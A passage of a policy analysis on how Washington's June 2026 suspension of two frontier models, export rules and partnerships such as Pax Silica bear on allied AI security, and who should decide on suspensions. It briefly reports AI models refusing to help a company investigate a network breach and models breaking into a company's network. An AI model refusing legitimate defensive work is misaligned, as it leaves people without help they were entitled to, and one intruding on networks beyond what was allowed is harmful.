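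In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh similarly recommends that companies plan for losing a model and consider spreading their work across several, while conceding that this may be costly and inefficient.

A short outage would not justify much of that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an allied government gets $100 million of value a year from an American model, and that an open-weight substitute would provide 60 per cent as much. Going without a model for 18 days costs it $4.9 million. Having the substitute ready cuts the loss to $2 million, a saving of only about $3 million. If the cut-off is permanent, the substitute saves $60 million a year. On 12 June no ally could tell which kind of cut-off it was facing, so the sensible response was to prepare for a permanent one.

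Once an ally has a working substitute, American access is worth only $40 million a year more to it than the substitute. In the compliance model, a club that expels one in five of the offenders it catches could get this ally to spend up to $47 million a year on security before it had the substitute, but only about $19 million afterward. The United States gave up part of its future influence over allies' security without asking them to make their security better.

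### What current arrangements ask of partners

An American programme that required allies to protect models in return for access would need a security standard and a way to suspend allies that fell short of it, but none of the main arrangements has both.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the directive, set up a voluntary process in which developers let the US government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release. According to RUSI, the government sees the model before any "trusted partner" does, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The order sets no security test that an allied government could pass to join the early users. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Spencer Fane. Yet Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable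 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, after the dispute, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration of December 2025, whose signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, promises cooperation to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not binding, and it has no security levels comparable to RAND's and no procedure for suspending a signatory.

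The American AI exports programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. Each package must include measures to secure the models and systems, which makes security the responsibility of the American sellers, who also want to make the sale. The order does not require the buying country to pass an inspection, although ordinary export controls can still stop a shipment.

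| Arrangement | Security demanded of a foreign partner | Way to suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Detailed conditions for approved data-centre operators | Loss of approved status |
| Executive order on frontier models, June 2026 | No published test | None; the government has used separate letters to labs |
| Pax Silica | General promises | None in the declaration |
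| American AI exports programme | Security measures in the seller's package | Ordinary export controls |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Limits on serving Chinese and other restricted customers | Licence refusal |

#### New licences for five countries

The last rule in the table comes closer to decertifying states. It repeals the diffusion rule and requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips to others, so its objection concerns how well those countries control the chips they receive. The requirement took effect on the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterwards.

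BIS did not publish a standard that the five countries had failed, or say what changes would restore easier access. Singapore lost that access less than a year after signing the Pax Silica declaration. The rule also exempts companies with American headquarters or parents, provided the exporters report the shipments. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. The security argument for the exemption is that American courts can more easily punish an American parent company. But the exemption also favours American business, and the Malaysian government may doubt that security is the reason for it.

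The same rule covers remote use of chips. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around shipment limits by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure US export rules use for chips. That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022.

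The condition still applies after delivery. The rule can cover an operator that bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A club could attach lasting security duties in the same way to chips or weights it has already handed over, though it would still need to detect members' violations.

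### What states could withhold

| Benefit | How quickly it can end | What the ally keeps | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Immediately, for new shipments | Chips already installed | Chinese chips, or computing rented elsewhere |
| Model weights | Immediately, for future versions | The current weights | Open-weight models |
| Use of a model hosted in the United States | Hours | Work already done with it | Open-weight or domestic models |
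| Early access to a new model | Hours, or at the next release | Flaws already found and fixed | Waiting for general release |
| Threat intelligence | Immediately, perhaps without the ally's knowledge | Old warnings | Its own agencies and security companies |

Early access to new models looks like the best of these for enforcing security. The supplier decides who gets it at each major release, so it can apply a security test without taking away something a hospital or power company already relies on. The test would also be relevant, because a thief who broke into a partner with Mythos 5 could use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. About 200 companies had Mythos access through Project Glasswing by June 2026. Anthropic said that month that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so an ally's banks and telephone companies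 would presumably lose a good deal if they were left out. But the benefit of early access lasts only until everyone can use an equally good model.

Chips are harder to replace, but withholding them takes longer to hurt an ally because installed chips keep working for years. The ally notices mainly when it wants to expand. Withholding chips is therefore useful in a slow dispute over whether a country will build secure facilities, but of little use if someone is copying model weights now.

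Handing over weights gives the supplier the least control, because an ally satisfied with the current version may not care about losing the next one. Threat intelligence is easy to withhold, but an ally without it, like an expelled lab, would be easier to attack, and any American weights it held would be less safe.

### Chinese models and domestic programmes

The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and are months behind the leading closed models, a lag that matters little for much ordinary work. In Anthropic's own tests after the June order, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report and wrote the same exploit code. Older and smaller models could also do this easy task, so the result does not show that Kimi equals Mythos 5 at difficult attacks. RUSI judges that some open-weight models are approaching the frontier on cybersecurity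 tests, but that closed models still have an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

Chinese models are already widely used. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Downloads are a crude measure of adoption, because one company may download a model many times and never use it for anything important. Singapore's choice is stronger evidence, because the country has good relations with Washington and could have built on an American model.

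Five US senators made the same argument in a letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published on 3 August. They warned that sudden restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones, and noted that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. Investors evidently expected the lab to gain customers, but the share price does not measure how many it gained. The senators also gave a more concrete example. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network that July, the company investigated with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help.

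Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back an open-weight model that an ally has downloaded, but the developer may stop publishing new versions. The senators list other dangers, including censorship and espionage. A defence ministry might reject Kimi for those reasons while a tax office accepts it. The threat of losing American models is therefore strongest for sensitive and technically demanding work, where a few months' lead matters and a Chinese substitute is least welcome.

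Domestic models are a less immediate alternative. RUSI mentions a British coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and a European Commission package to support home-grown AI and the computing behind it. Both were announced around the time of the June order, but projects of that size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the order can at most have added support for them. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION are mostly meant to serve local languages and needs, and do not rival the best American systems.

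Most of these alternatives also run on American-designed chips. An ally can replace Claude with Qwen in a few weeks, but it still needs computing power to run it. Unless Chinese chips improve faster than expected, the United States would lose much of its influence over models before it lost its influence over computing. If it restricted chips more often to compensate, allies would have another reason to buy Chinese ones.

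### Who should decide on a suspension

Allied governments have good reason to want a say in decertification, because the June order showed that good security does not protect their access. The United States also has commercial interests in the outcome, as the November rule's exemption for American companies illustrates, so it should not decide alone whether to decertify its competitors.

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse "those placed on the wrong side of the line" have. It contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when officials may demand access to a model. The American senators want similar safeguards for companies, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and a route to appeal. They also asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting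 allied users. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The first American argument for unilateral control is speed. A committee of a dozen governments could not have met in 90 minutes, and waiting for it would be foolish if somebody is copying weights. Some of the evidence may also come from spies or intercepted messages, which the United States could not show to every member without risking its sources. American companies developed most of the models in question, and the United States would lose the most if a rival stole them.

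A joint body might also protect its own members. If suspension required unanimity, a country through which chips were leaking to China could veto the finding against it. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the November rule because China had been exploiting gaps in export controls for years. From that point of view, it would be absurd to give the countries where the gaps exist a vote on closing them.

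These arguments support letting the United States act first, but they are much weaker support for letting it keep a suspension in place without review. In June, the central technical question was whether Fable 5 had helped the Amazon researchers do anything that other models could not. Independent testers with access to the report could probably have answered that in a few days. The government took two weeks to let any organisation back in and 18 days to lift the order, and it has never publicly explained why it changed its mind.

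A workable division of power would let the United States suspend an ally's access immediately for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. Access would then return automatically unless a panel found that the ally had breached a standard written in advance. The panel could decide by majority vote, without the accused country, and a few cleared experts from other members could examine secret evidence. The United States would keep a separate right to end access for political reasons, but it would have to state that they were political and give several months' notice. This would stop it from presenting a trade dispute as a security failure.

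Two weeks might be too short to investigate a sophisticated theft, as American officials could object, but the panel could extend a suspension if investigators needed more time. It would be harder to make the US government obey a decision it dislikes. As long as the models run in American data centres under American law, access can't resume without the government's permission, even if the panel orders it. Congress would have to bind the executive branch in advance, which it has not yet done even for American customers.

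The allies have bargaining power because the chips that American labs need depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory, which no other country can replace quickly. A government that threatened to withhold them over every disagreement would soon face the same suspicion that the United States does now. But allies could reasonably make continued exports part of the same agreement, so that the United States would also risk losing these supplies if it ignored the panel.
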